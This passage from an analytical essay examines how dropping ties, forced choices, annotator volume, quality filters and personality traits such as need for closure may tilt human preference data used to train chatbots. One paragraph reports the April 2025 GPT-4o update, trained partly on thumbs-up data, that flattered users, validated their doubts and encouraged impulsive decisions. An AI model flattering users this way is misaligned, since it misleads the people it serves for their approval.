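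The strength of people's ratings may also depend on who trained them. In HelpSteer3, Scale AI managed the annotators for general, science and programming questions, and most of their averaged ratings were around "better" for one response or the other. A second company, Translated, managed the annotators for questions in other languages, and their averages clustered around zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have taught its annotators, deliberately or not, to give stronger judgments. They also suggest that the questions in other languages may have been easier, so the responses differed less.

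The second explanation looks better because Scale AI also managed the annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference, where the ratings clustered around zero too and the prompts came from the same older source as those Translated's annotators judged. However, Scale AI could have changed how it trained annotators between the two projects. If it did, a developer who used the scaled loss on HelpSteer3 would be giving extra weight to one company's rating style.

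### Forced choice

A project can avoid having to drop ties by not letting annotators choose them. Nvidia left the "equally good" option out of HelpSteer2-Preference to reduce what Wang and colleagues call "sitting-on-the-fence behavior" and to make annotators look more closely at small differences. Annotators could still skip a task or mark both responses as invalid.

Some evidence suggests that direct comparisons record slight preferences that would otherwise be missed. The same annotators also scored each response separately for helpfulness on a five-point scale. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, the direct comparison still showed a consistent preference for one of them in 45.5% of cases.

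With a forced choice, everyone's decision rate is 100%, the covariance is zero and the recorded share equals the average of the p_i. The tilt from dropped ties disappears, but consistent annotators still push harder than wavering ones. Imagine 40 people choosing between the blunt response to the short story (A) and the kind one (B). Ten of them choose the kind response 90% of the time. The other thirty lean towards the blunt one, but only just, and choose it 55% of the time. If each person answers once, the blunt response gets an average of

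10 × 0.10 + 30 × 0.55 = 17.5 votes out of 40, or 43.75%

The option loses even though thirty of the forty annotators lean towards it. Each of those thirty contributes only +0.1, while each of the ten who consistently oppose it contributes −0.8, so one consistent annotator cancels out eight wavering ones.

Whether this is a mistake depends on why the thirty waver. In the Bradley–Terry formula, how often someone chooses a response indicates how strongly they prefer it, so choosing it 55% of the time indicates a very slight preference. If the thirty see the two responses as nearly equal while the ten care a great deal, the average reflects that. But someone who firmly prefers the blunt response will also choose it 55% of the time if they answer at random nine times out of ten because the texts are long and they are tired, and their firm preference will then appear slight in the data.

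A developer who has only one answer from each person can't tell these cases apart. Christiano and colleagues accounted for careless answers by assuming that every response had a 10% chance of being random. They used the same rate for everyone, so this couldn't restore the influence of people who make more slips than others.

The cancelling also helps when people with no opinion are forced to choose. If they pick a side at random, their average push is zero, so they don't systematically shift the result. Their answers do add noise, but a larger dataset can average it out.

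### Volume and filters

Annotators also differ in how many comparisons they complete. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that, at one stage of the project, roughly 20 crowd workers had supplied about 80% of Anthropic's data, an average of about 4% each. Most of the data came from Mechanical Turk, where people worked much faster than on Upwork, the other site Anthropic used. Anthropic says Upwork makes it easier to pay by the hour and therefore to reward high-quality work.

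Paying annotators by the task gives more influence to those who work fast. Suppose everyone in the car keys example works the same hours, but a decisive person finishes two comparisons in the time a hesitant person needs for one. After ties are removed, each decisive person counts as much as 3.8 hesitant people, and the recorded share for "take the keys" rises to 60.1%. This increases the tilt from 5.6 points to 11.1.

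Anthropic's figures show that a few people's habits can dominate a dataset. If its 20 most prolific workers all tended to decide quickly, the other workers could do little to offset it. The figures don't show whether those 20 were decisive, since a hesitant person who worked long hours could also have been among them. HelpSteer3 drew on more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. With three to five judgments per comparison, that is about 20 to 30 judgments per annotator on average for the pairs that Nvidia kept, although a small group could have done much of the work.

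Most projects also filter people or answers for quality. One method is to keep the annotators who agree with a reference, as OpenAI did when it screened the InstructGPT labelers against its own researchers. Suppose the researchers prefer A on a certain kind of pair. An annotator who picks A 90% of the time passes easily. One who picks A only 55% of the time barely beats chance and may be rejected. One who consistently picks B scores lowest and is removed. This kind of screen therefore favors decisive annotators who share the researchers' views over both hesitant annotators and decisive ones who disagree.

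Anthropic spot-checked workers' writing instead of filtering workers by agreement. It guessed that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations with the AI would also be good judges. Its researchers later found that they agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time, which they considered poor. Spot checks of writing are probably less directly connected to decisiveness than an agreement test is, and they may favor thoughtful people who hesitate.

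Nvidia filtered individual annotators' scores in both HelpSteer datasets. Three to five people judged each comparison on a scale from −3 to 3 with no zero. Nvidia kept the three scores closest to each other, discarded the comparison if those three were more than two points apart, and rounded their average to a whole number. It didn't train on comparisons whose rounded average was zero. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the two-point limit removed 10% of the comparisons, and another 22% had a rounded average of zero.

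Under these rules, when Nvidia had three scores for a comparison, it trained on that comparison only if all three indicated the same winner. If three scores within two points of each other indicate different winners, they must all be 1s and −1s, and their average rounds to zero. Most close questions, which hesitant annotators would find hardest, therefore drop out, whether the people who judged them were decisive or hesitant.

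The scaled loss also gives strong majorities more weight than mild ones. If five annotators give scores of 3, 3, 2, −1 and −1, Nvidia's method keeps the first three and rounds their average to 3. If the scores are 1, 1, 1, −3 and −3, it keeps the three mild scores, which average 1. The majority's preference is used in both cases, but it counts three times as much in training in the first case as in the second.

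Some filters favor hesitant annotators. A project that rejects answers given too quickly will lose more records from decisive annotators like Petra. In the car keys example, removing a fifth of the decisive group's records would lower the recorded share for "take the keys" from 54.6% to 52.6%. Reaching the true 49% would require removing nearly half of that group's records. The correction would also be crude, because a time limit rejects quick answers from experienced annotators who saw the answer at once as well as from careless ones.

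### Feedback from users who choose to give it

Chatbot users can often rate an answer with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, but they usually don't have to. A user's decision rate is the chance that they click either one, which may be very low. Suppose a chatbot effusively praises the business plans of 1,000 users. The praise delights 200 of them, and 10% of those click thumbs-up. It mildly annoys the other 800, and 1% of those click thumbs-down. The company receives 20 thumbs-up and 8 thumbs-down, so 71% of the feedback is positive even though 80% of the users would have preferred a more restrained answer.

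Bethlehem shows that the formula for nonresponse also covers surveys in which people select themselves, but that the possible error is far greater. He compares a Dutch survey that had a random sample and a response rate of about 60% with a 2006 online survey that anybody could fill in. About 170,000 people took the online survey, but they made up only 1.3% of the adult population. The survey's maximum possible bias was more than ten times that of the random sample. For a yes-or-no question, this limit is too high to rule out any possible error.

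OpenAI used such feedback in training a well-documented update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. It released the update in April 2025 and began to withdraw it within days. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. It also noted that user feedback sometimes favors more agreeable answers.

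OpenAI attributes the flattery to what users reward, not to which users rate answers. Both could easily have contributed, since people who feel strongly about an answer have more reason to rate it. But OpenAI published no comparison between users who rate answers and users who don't, and the flattery might have appeared even if everyone had rated them.

OpenAI also had to weigh clear signals against hesitant ones when it decided whether to release the update. The small group of users who tried it in advance seemed to like it, and most of the automated tests looked good. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but they couldn't point to a measurement. OpenAI went with the users' positive signals and later described this as "the wrong call".

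## Whether readiness to decide is a stable trait

Premise 2 is that readiness to decide is partly a personal trait. Psychologists have studied two traits, need for closure and indecisiveness, that could make some people hesitate more than others on all kinds of questions.

### Need for closure

The psychologist Arie Kruglanski defined need for closure in 1990 as the desire for "an answer on a given topic, any answer", as opposed to confusion and ambiguity. He and Donna Webster later distinguished two urges within it, to settle on an answer quickly ("seizing") and to hold on to it ("freezing"). In the car keys example, seizing would make Petra pick a response soon after reading both, and freezing would make her stick with it when a colleague pointed out the other's strengths.

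The urge to decide quickly and the urge to stick with a decision don't always go together. Jaume, Schetsche and colleagues (2022), in *Factor Structure and Internal Consistency on a Reduced Version*, measured them separately in Argentinian students. The correlation was only 0.29 on a 14-item questionnaire and 0.22 on a shorter one, where 0 would mean the traits were unrelated and 1 a perfect match. An annotator who decides quickly may therefore still be willing to reconsider.

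Webster and Kruglanski introduced the best-known questionnaire in *Individual differences in need for cognitive closure* (1994). It has 42 statements covering five facets of the trait, and people usually rate their agreement with each from 1 to 6. The examples below appear in two later studies that used it, *Ambiguity and uncertainty tolerance, need for cognition, and their association with stress* and *Motivation to comply with task rules and multitasking performance* (Szumowska, Kossowska and Roets, 2018).

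| Facet | Sample statement |
|---|---|
| Preference for order | "I like to have a plan for everything and a place for everything" |
| Preference for predictability | "I don't like to be with people who are capable of unexpected actions" |
| Decisiveness | "I usually make important decisions quickly and confidently" |
| Discomfort with ambiguity | "I don't like situations that are uncertain" |
| Closed-mindedness | "I do not usually consult many different opinions before forming my own view" |

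Because 42 statements take a while to answer, Roets and Van Hiel, in *Item selection and validation of a brief, 15-item version*, used answers from 1,584 people to choose three statements for each facet. When 93 people completed this short version twice, a month apart, their two scores correlated at 0.79, so most people kept roughly the same position relative to others. The short version also has high internal consistency, meaning that answers to its statements tend to agree. Pehlivanova, Weiler and Greyson (2024), in *Cognitive styles and psi*, give a figure of 0.87, where 1 is the maximum, and found 0.83 in their own sample.

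A month is a short time, though, and the trait may change over years. Growiec and Szumowska (2026), in *Need for cognitive closure predicts preference for similar others*, suggest, but didn't test, that people who mix mostly with others like themselves may gradually come to want closure more.

### Wanting an answer and being able to reach one

A person might agree that they "make important decisions quickly and confidently" because they can't stand waiting, or because answers come easily to them. This ambiguity caused years of argument about the questionnaire, since people's decisiveness scores were only weakly related to their scores on the other four facets.

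Roets (2007) argued in *The need for closure concept disclosed* that the original decisiveness statements mainly measure ability. Among 164 students, scores on them correlated at 0.56 with a separate questionnaire about the ability to reach clear answers. Roets and Van Hiel wrote six new statements about wanting a quick decision, and scores on those correlated with ability at only 0.11, which could easily be due to chance.

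The students also did three tasks that measured how soon they would settle for a guess. They estimated probabilities that they couldn't work out in their heads, identified digits shown for 30 milliseconds, and solved analogies, some of which had no correct answer. After Roets controlled for ability, the new statements explained a further 5% of the differences in how soon students settled. The original statements explained about 1%, too little to distinguish from zero.

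Many researchers therefore use the new statements or leave the facet out. Szumowska and colleagues left out both decisiveness and closed-mindedness because other research suggested that these facets measure more than motivation. Leaving them out makes sense for psychologists who want to isolate a motive, but a developer who wants to predict ties may have less reason to separate motivation from ability, because an annotator's decision rate probably depends on both.

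### Indecisiveness

*I Know What I Like* (Appel, Englich and Burghardt, 2021) defines indecisiveness as a general difficulty making decisions, and distinguishes it from indecision, which means being undecided about one particular matter. The most widely used questionnaire, by Frost and Shows, has 15 statements about worry, fear and delay, such as "I often worry about making the wrong decision". Another, by Germeijs and De Boeck, covers signs ranging from how people behave when they face a decision to whether they know how to make one.

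Indecisiveness scores seem about as stable as need-for-closure scores. *Indecisiveness moderates the relationship between rumination modes and depressive symptoms* gives a retest correlation of 0.88 for an 11-item version of the Frost and Shows questionnaire.

People can have a high need for closure and still be indecisive. Owen, for example, might lie awake because he hates leaving the car keys question open. In *Individual differences in response to uncertainty and decision making*, Jaśko, Czernatowicz-Kukuczka and colleagues (2015) found that need for closure correlated at 0.49 with a measure of anxiety among 115 students. The measure included statements such as "I worry about making mistakes", and Frost and Shows considered worry about mistakes the basis of indecisiveness.

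Jaśko and colleagues also describe an experiment by Kossowska and Bar-Tal in which a higher need for closure was associated with quicker, simpler decisions only among people who believed they could reach an answer. Among those who doubted their ability, it was associated with slower, more complex decisions.

### What the questionnaires predict

If these traits affect annotation, people's scores should predict how they behave when facing a choice. In the vignette study of students' decisions, Berens and Funke gave each participant eight versions of one situation, such as choosing between two seminars, and varied the deadline, the appeal of the options and how much information was missing. Indecisiveness correlated at 0.21 with how many decisions a person postponed, which is modest given that the questionnaire itself was about putting off decisions. In the main analysis, each additional point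 of indecisiveness multiplied the odds of postponing by 1.32, while a distant deadline multiplied them by 48. Participants postponed 24% of decisions when they had plenty of time and 2% when they had little.

In a smaller experiment, Roets also found that circumstances can hide differences between people. Thirty-nine students rated how much they would like a person described by a single adjective while remembering a string of letters. Students who scored high on the new decisiveness statements answered faster than the rest when told to prioritize the rating. When students were told to prioritize the letters, the average rating time fell from 5.1 to 3.7 seconds and the difference between the groups disappeared.

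Rushing an annotation project might make its annotators more alike in how readily they decide, as a deadline tomorrow might for students, who would gain nothing by postponing. But an annotator in a hurry can press the tie button and move on, so time pressure might also increase ties, especially among annotators who find choosing hard.

People with a higher need for closure can even be slower to decide. In an online game, Jaśko and colleagues showed players 25 grey boxes, each hiding one of two colors, and asked which color was more common. Players could open as many boxes as they liked before answering. In the version where opening boxes was free, students with a higher need for closure took slightly longer to decide (a correlation of 0.20). They also opened slightly more boxes, although this was statistically significant only after the researchers removed one unusual participant.

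A second study, with 223 people, tested whether information about other players would change this. The researchers told one group that other players opened eight boxes on average and were right 90% of the time. They told another group that the average was 24 boxes, and gave a third group no figure. In the third group, people with a higher need for closure again opened more boxes (0.27) and took longer (0.33). In the eight-box group, the relationship was slightly negative, and it differed significantly from that in the group given no figure.

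The researchers' explanation is that people high in need for closure want an answer they can trust, so they keep searching until they find a basis for one. In rounds where people lost points for each box they opened, need for closure had no reliable effect on how many they opened. Annotation paid per task resembles those rounds because every extra minute of reading lowers the annotator's hourly earnings.

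Decision time is not a reliable sign of indecisiveness either. Some earlier studies found that indecisive people take longer to decide, others that they can be faster. Appel and colleagues asked 151 people to rate the attractiveness of faces, expecting indecisive participants to be slower and to give more similar ratings. Indecisive participants were slightly faster, perhaps because they wanted to finish an unpleasant task, but this difference disappeared when the researchers counted only faces of the sex each participant preferred. Their ratings varied as much as everyone else's. Three more studies, with chocolate and other food, also found no reliable sign that indecisive people have trouble working out what they like.

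These were easy judgments about familiar things, unlike the choice between a father's independence and other people's safety. Appel and colleagues also mention an earlier survey on controversial topics, in which indecisive people answered "I don't know" more often. Of these results, that one is the closest to annotators marking ties on difficult questions.

### Habits in using answer scales

An annotator who decides easily may still habitually give mild answers. Survey researchers call such habits response styles. *The Relationship of Insufficient Effort Responding and Response Styles* describes a midpoint style, a tendency to choose the middle of a scale, and an extreme style, a tendency to choose its ends. People bring both habits to many different questions. Annotators can't show a midpoint style on a scale with an even number of options, because there is no middle to choose.

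These habits are fairly consistent within a person. *Subjective data, objective data and the role of bias in predictive modelling* reports that long-term research has found them relatively stable, and *What If Applicants Fake Their Responses?* adds that they carry over between questionnaires about different traits. Minusa, Matsumura and colleagues (2024) found personal habits even when people repeatedly rated their own state with a slider. On sliders with opposite feelings at the two ends and a neutral middle, they often saw people whose answers clustered slightly to either side of the middle.

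A preference scale that runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better" has the same layout. An annotator with this habit would rarely record a tie but usually choose "slightly better". Under Nvidia's scaled loss or Meta's rule for Llama 3, the annotator would lose influence because of how they use the scale, even if they felt as strongly as everyone else.

An annotator who marks few ties doesn't necessarily give strong ratings. *Distinguishing Between Models for Extreme and Midpoint Response Styles* compares statistical models that treat extreme and midpoint responding as opposite ends of one tendency with models that treat them as separate tendencies. If they are separate, an annotator could avoid both the middle and the extremes of the scale.

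### How much comes from the person

Berens and Funke also calculated that differences between people accounted for 7.8% of the variation in postponing. The other 92.2% was variation within each person's answers, which includes both the effects of the situations and chance.

A share of 7.8% sounds negligible, but it describes single answers, which are always noisy. An annotator may judge hundreds of comparisons, and over that many answers the noise averages out. If a share ρ of the variation in single answers lies between people, and everyone judges k similar comparisons, the share of the variation in people's averages that reflects lasting differences between them is

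kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.078, this is 40% for eight answers and 89% for 100, so even a weak personal tendency would show up clearly in annotators' decision rates.

The differences could still be modest. Participants postponed about 13% of decisions on average, and a between-person share of 7.8% implies that their underlying rates typically differed from this average by about 9 percentage points. If annotators vary as much in their use of ties, a fairly decisive one would tie on 4% of comparisons and a fairly hesitant one on 22%. Dropping the ties would then give the decisive annotator about 1.2 times the weight of the hesitant one, compared with 1.9 times in the invented car keys example.

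This is only a rough guide. Each participant saw versions of a single situation, and people planning an evening out postponed about 1.5 of their eight decisions, while people choosing an apartment postponed about 0.5. Some of the apparent difference between people therefore came from the situations. But the researchers deliberately made the eight versions very different, which increased the variation within each person's answers. In a project whose comparisons were all about equally hard, differences between people might account for a larger share of the variation.

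None of these studies observed annotators judging AI responses, so they support premise 2 only indirectly. The kidney experiment by McElfresh and colleagues was more like annotation, and some of its participants never used the coin flip they were offered. A count of ties from an ordinary preference dataset can be a misleading measure of readiness to decide, because an annotator with many ties may have received more evenly matched pairs.

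Separating the annotator's effect from the pair's would require many annotators to judge the same pairs, with a tie option and some pairs repeated. An analyst could then estimate how much of the variation in ties comes from the annotator, how much from the pair, and how much from chance. The analyst should also check whether an annotator's hesitancy depends on the kind of pair, since someone might hesitate over family dilemmas but never over computer code.

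*Intolerance of uncertainty causally affects indecisiveness* and *The Effect of Intolerance of Uncertainty on Indecisiveness* both adapt the Frost and Shows statements to refer to a specific decision, as in "I become anxious when making this decision". If annotators answered both the general and the specific versions, a developer could check whether ties come mainly from generally indecisive annotators or from comparisons that most people find hard.

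### Why a high need for closure doesn't make someone a decisive annotator

Berens and Funke's results count against using need for closure, a dislike of open questions, as a stand-in for decisiveness. Need for closure correlated at 0.06 with postponing a decision and at −0.02 with refusing both options, and neither figure differed reliably from zero. People with a higher need for closure found the choices slightly harder (0.17).

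A tie button may weaken the connection further. Unlike postponing a decision, marking two responses as equal finishes the task. An annotator who wants any answer rather than none could therefore be satisfied with "equal", particularly if the project's guidelines allow it.

Guidelines may influence annotators with a high need for closure more than others. In three experiments, Szumowska and colleagues gave people a search task and a second task on the same screen, and told them either to do both or to concentrate on one. People with a higher need for closure generally followed these instructions more closely. In the experiment that varied how important the work seemed, they did so only when told that it measured an important ability.

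If annotators behave similarly, those with a high need for closure will state a preference in almost every comparison when the guidelines tell them to choose unless the two responses are identical. If the project encourages ties, as OpenAI's InstructGPT project did, the same people might record more ties than their colleagues.

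## Which groups of people hesitate more

Premise 3 is that hesitant people hold different values from decisive people. If so, a group that hesitates more than others may also want different things from a chatbot. Psychologists have studied differences in hesitation most closely between political groups, whose values clearly differ.

### Politics and need for closure

People who want definite answers tend to be somewhat more conservative. *Political conservatism as motivated social cognition* (Jost, Glaser and colleagues, 2003) combined research from 12 countries and found a correlation of 0.26 between conservatism and needs for order, structure and closure. A later review by Jost and others, covering 181 studies and about 134,000 people, again linked need for closure to conservatism, according to NYU. With a correlation of 0.26, the more conservative of two randomly chosen people will have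 the stronger need for closure about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no relationship.

The relationship between conservatism and closed-mindedness also changes with time and place. *The Changing Association Between Political Ideology and Closed-Mindedness* (Acosta and Kemmelmeier, 2022) pooled data on more than 200,000 people, with "closed-mindedness" covering need for closure, dogmatism, dislike of ambiguity and similar traits. In the United States, the correlation between closed-mindedness and social conservatism fell from 0.25 in 1948 to 0.15 in 2019. The correlation with economic conservatism was weaker throughout. Across 18 other countries, the correlation with social conservatism peaked at 0.34 in 1977 and had fallen to 0.08 by 2018, which was not distinguishable from zero.

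Acosta and Kemmelmeier suggest that closed-minded people prefer whatever is familiar, and that liberal ideas have become more familiar. They also mention research in which closed-minded people tended to hold left-wing views in formerly communist countries, where people had grown up with a state-run economy. A developer who recruits annotators in dozens of countries therefore can't assume that those with a high need for closure all lean the same way politically.

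Annotators' moral values bear more directly on what they judge than their party labels do. Suppose an employee asks a chatbot what to do about a manager who is falsifying safety records. One response recommends going straight to the regulator, and the other recommends raising the problem inside the company first. An annotator who values loyalty and respect for authority may prefer the second.

*"Closing" on Group-Centrism* (Baldner and Pierro, 2024) combined 28 studies with 7,591 participants. Need for closure correlated at 0.31 with the importance people gave to loyalty, authority and purity, and at 0.13 with the importance they gave to care and fairness. People with a higher need for closure therefore tended to value both sets more, but the link was stronger for the values that concern the group. Both correlations may partly reflect a habit of agreeing with questionnaire statements, and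 25 of the 28 studies used Italian or American participants.

These results would support premise 3 if need for closure made people decisive annotators, but Berens and Funke found almost no correlation (0.06) between need for closure and postponing a choice. If need for closure were the only link between hesitation and caring about loyalty, authority and purity, the two would correlate at about 0.06 × 0.31, or 0.02. Hesitant people would then care slightly more about loyalty, the opposite of the usual stereotype.

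### Confidence and caution

Confidence might be a better guide to who picks a side. In 14 studies with 4,575 participants, the psychologists Benjamin Ruisch and Chadly Stern found that conservatives were more confident than liberals on a wide range of tasks, as Dolan (2020), in *Study*, reported for the news site PsyPost. Participants recalled details of their everyday surroundings in one study, estimated how far away objects were in another, and in a third memorized color patterns and could bet a little money on their performance. The two groups almost never differed in accuracy.

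Need for closure explained part of the gap. Conservatives agreed more often with statements about being impatient for a solution, and they considered fewer alternatives before answering. Ruisch told Dolan that other causes remained unidentified. He suspected that conservatives live among people like themselves more often than liberals do, which gives them less reason to doubt their own judgment.

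The gap may have more to do with a period of American politics than with conservatism itself. *Are conservatives overconfident?* (2015), a paper in political economy, also finds that conservatives have been more overconfident than liberals in recent election years, but it reports that the two groups appear to have been equally overconfident in 1980 and earlier.

Confidence also differs from readiness to choose. Participants in the distance study gave an estimate even when they felt unsure of it. Similarly, a forced choice produces one record from each annotator, whether confident or doubtful. The gap in confidence would affect annotators' weights only if doubtful people marked more ties or gave weaker ratings, which seems likely, but these tasks didn't measure that. The tasks also had correct answers, unlike the question of the father's car keys.

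Another large set of tests suggests the opposite. Zmigrod, Eisenberg and colleagues (2021), in *The cognitive and perceptual correlates of ideological attitudes*, surveyed 334 Americans who had completed 37 cognitive tasks and 22 personality questionnaires about two years earlier. They analysed the two-choice tasks with a drift-diffusion model, which assumes that a person gathers noisy evidence for each answer until the balance reaches a threshold. People with a higher threshold need more evidence before they answer, so they are slower but make fewer mistakes. In a standard version of the model, someone who is right 75% of the time could reach 90% by doubling their threshold, but would take about 3.2 times as long to decide.

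Conservatives had higher thresholds, which Zmigrod and colleagues call greater caution. Caution and confidence could go together, since a person who waits for more evidence might reasonably feel surer at the end. But greater caution doesn't fit Ruisch's description of conservatives as quick, intuitive deciders. It also doesn't fit neatly with the participants' own questionnaires, in which conservatives came out as more impulsive. The caution appeared in rapid perceptual judgments, and people may well treat those differently from a page of advice about a parent.

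### Strong views on either side

Decisiveness may depend more on how strongly people hold their views than on which views they hold. *Are economists overconfident* examines a panel that asks economists about policy questions, lets them answer "uncertain" and has them rate their confidence in each answer. This format closely resembles a preference task with a tie button. The paper reports that economists with stronger ideologies tended to be more confident on ideologically charged topics, sometimes in opposite directions.

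If annotators behave like this, political moderates will lose influence to people on both sides. Equal numbers of confident partisans would largely cancel each other out on a plain left-right question, but not on one where left and right agree against the middle. Suppose annotators choose between a chatbot that takes a firm position on immigration and one that explains several positions. Suppose also that 40 partisans from both sides have the same decision rate and lean as the decisive group in the car keys example, and 60 moderates have those of the hesitant group. After the developer drops the ties, the firm answer gets 54.6% of the recorded votes, compared with 49% if everyone had chosen. A left-right audit of the model could miss this tilt toward firm answers.

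People with strong views don't seem to be more confident about everything. In *Metacognitive Failure as a Feature of Those Holding Radical Beliefs*, participants judged which of two flickering patches had more dots and rated how sure they were. Dogmatic people were about as accurate as others and no more overconfident. They were slightly worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, but dogmatism accounted for only about 1% of the variation in this ability. An annotator with strong political views may therefore decide quickly on immigration but hesitate as much as anyone over a short story.

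Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025), who disagreed about political rigidity, tested it together in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right*. They started with 44 ways of measuring it, including need for closure. The only one all sides accepted was how far people change their beliefs when they see evidence. The team then ran two studies with 6,181 Americans, using political statements balanced between left and right, such as claims about how the economy does under each party.

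Conservatives changed their beliefs less than liberals, but the average difference was about a twentieth of a standard deviation. A randomly chosen conservative would be more rigid than a randomly chosen liberal about 51% of the time. People with more extreme views were also slightly more rigid, though less consistently in the first study than in the second. Bowes and colleagues conclude that broad claims about strong associations between ideology and belief updating are probably unwarranted. They measured how much people hold on to a belief, which Kruglanski calls "freezing", so their results don't show whether one side is quicker to choose in the first place.

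### Culture, gender and education

Students' self-reported indecisiveness varies by country. Yates and colleagues found more indecisiveness among Japanese students than among Chinese or American ones. Li, Masuda and a co-author found that Chinese students in Hong Kong were more indecisive than Canadians of European descent. These results don't necessarily conflict, because students in Hong Kong and mainland China grew up in different societies and the comparison groups differed.

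Li and Masuda suggest that people in some cultures hesitate more because their culture makes them more comfortable with contradiction. Ng and Hynie proposed the same explanation for Canadians of East Asian descent. Someone who readily accepts that opposing claims can both contain truth will more often see the merits of both options, as Owen did with the car keys. If correct, this explanation would support premise 3, because the same outlook could both cause the tie and affect which kind of response the person prefers. But the participants were mostly students answering questionnaires about themselves, and cultures may also differ in how willing people are to admit indecision.

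Culture might also help explain the weaker ratings on HelpSteer3's questions in other languages, along with differences in the questions and the annotators' training.

Some studies of indecisiveness find gender differences. Rassin and Muris, for example, found that women scored higher than men in a student sample. In political surveys, women and people with less education or lower incomes tend to answer "don't know" more often. Some of these respondents may never have thought about the policy, while others may know as much as the people who answer but be less willing to guess. A project that drops ties gives less weight to annotators who mark them because they are less willing to guess. If women do this more often than men, women's preferences would count for less.

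An education gap in a public survey may not carry over to annotators. Answering a survey question about trade policy requires prior knowledge, whereas an annotator has both responses on the screen. Projects also select their annotators, as OpenAI did with a screening test, so the least educated and least confident people may be excluded before they compare any responses.

### Annotators who answer "unsure"

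Few datasets record both who the annotators are and how often they can't decide. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), by Google researchers and academic partners, presents one that does. Its annotators judged the safety of conversations in which a human had tried to provoke a chatbot into a bad answer. In the part with the most balanced demographics, 123 Americans each judged the same 350 conversations, answering "yes", "no" or "unsure" to questions about harm, bias, misinformation and other problems.

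After removing 19 people for poor work, the team had 36,400 overall ratings, one from each of 104 people for each conversation. About 60% were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". A single "yes" answer made the whole rating "unsafe", even if the person was unsure about everything else. A rating counted as "unsure" only if the person answered "unsure" at least once and never answered "yes". The "unsafe" total therefore includes some ratings from people who were partly unsure, and the 6% isn't comparable with the share of ties in a project where people choose between two responses.

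Aroyo and colleagues plot the three kinds of rating by gender and by ethnic group as an illustration, but they don't test in the main text whether some groups are unsure more often. Such a test on DICES could rule out a very large difference between groups but could easily miss a moderate one, because the 36,400 ratings come from only 57 women and 47 men, and each person's habits affect 350 ratings. If people's "unsure" rates typically differ from the average by 8 percentage points, women and men would have to differ by about 3 points, half the overall "unsure" rate, before the gap could be distinguished from chance. For the 25 white and 22 Latine raters, the gap would have to be nearly 5 points.

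The dataset's quality filter removed 14 of the 61 men and 5 of the 62 women, based on a comparison of the original and final pools. Chance alone would produce a gap this large only two or three times in a hundred. The team looked for signs such as suspiciously fast work and giving every conversation the same label. The published counts don't separate these reasons, so we can't tell whether the removed men were hasty, decisive or not reading.

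The people in DICES aren't typical annotators. The team aimed for equal numbers in 12 combinations of age and ethnic group, and nearly half of the final 104 annotators belonged to Generation Z. A second set of 990 conversations had 93 annotators in India and 80 in the United States before quality checks. Most annotation projects, as Aroyo and colleagues point out, use three to five people per item, which is far too few to compare groups on the same conversation.

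Groups sometimes differ in their judgments of AI safety data. Aroyo and colleagues cite work by Goyal and others in which African American and LGBTQ raters judged the toxicity of comments differently from people in neither group. If one of these groups also hesitated more, dropping its uncertain answers would leave its judgments underrepresented in the data, but evidence that these groups differ in hesitation is still missing.

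### Habits with rating scales

Groups could differ in what they mean by "slightly better" even when everyone states a preference. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, tested whether people treat the steps on a scale as equal by surveying 1,127 adults in the United States and Britain in April 2026. Participants rated their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, then moved sliders along a line to show how far apart the eleven numbers had seemed to them.

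The researchers gave each person a score for uneven spacing:

C = SD(gaps) / largest possible SD(gaps)

SD is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the gaps differ from each other. Equal gaps give a C of 0, and a scale with all the distance in one gap gives a C of 1. On a scale with four strengths of preference, an annotator who puts 20% of the distance between the first two labels, 20% between the next two and 60% between the last two has a C of 0.4. For this annotator, "significantly better" means much more than "better", while for someone with a C of 0 it is only one more equal step.

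The average score was about 0.17, so most people's spacing was fairly even. Demographic characteristics explained less than 6% of the variation between individuals. More educated people and those who identified as white spaced the scale slightly more evenly, but Kaiser and Lepinteur found few other demographic differences. Even at 6%, predicting each person's score from their demographics would produce errors about 97% as large as guessing the average for everyone.

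This counts against the idea that a rule such as Nvidia's scaled loss systematically favors certain demographic groups because those groups read the labels differently. The evidence is indirect, since a life satisfaction scale involves no choice between options and a person can space a scale evenly while never using its ends. In Ghafouri and colleagues' work on preference data itself, personal traits barely predicted which people answered inconsistently, so traits seem to be a poor shortcut for identifying them.

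### From a group average to one annotator

A developer who knew that one group hesitated more would still know little about any one member. The correlations between politics and need for closure, for example, are so weak that many liberals want closure more than the typical conservative does. Giving every liberal annotator extra weight, on the assumption that liberals second-guess themselves, would add weight to many decisive people's answers and none to a hesitant conservative's.

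Weak relationships can still add up across a whole dataset, but the resulting tilt is smaller than in the invented examples. In the car keys example, decision rate and lean were perfectly correlated because everyone in the decisive group had the same lean. If the correlation were 0.26 and both measures varied as much as before, dropping ties would cause an error of 1.4 percentage points instead of 5.6.

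Group averages may not even give the right direction. The covariance that determines the error has two parts:

Cov(d, p) = covariance between group averages + average covariance within groups

Suppose two equally large groups decide on 90% and 86% of comparisons, and lean towards the firmer response 60% and 50% of the time. Based on these averages alone, dropping ties should favor the firmer response by about 0.1 percentage points. Now suppose that, within each group, more decisive people lean slightly more towards the gentler response than less decisive people do, with a correlation of −0.1. If decision rates within each group typically vary by 9 points and leans by 20, this effect within groups outweighs the effect of the difference between them, and dropping ties favors the gentler response by about 0.1 points overall.

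## Whether hesitant people would have chosen differently

Group averages are only weak evidence of what hesitant annotators want. Researchers can test premise 3 more directly by giving two similar groups the same questions and letting only one group avoid choosing. They can then use the other group's answers to roughly estimate what the hesitant people would have picked.

### Coin flips and forced choices

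McElfresh and colleagues ran a test of this kind as a pilot for their larger kidney experiment. Everyone judged the same 15 pairs of imaginary patients, but 62 people could answer "flip a coin" while the other 60 had to choose a patient. The paper's appendix lists slightly smaller groups, but the vote totals match 62 and 60.

The same patient won in both groups in all 15 cases, but the losing patients' share of the vote depended on how people could answer and how the coin flips counted:

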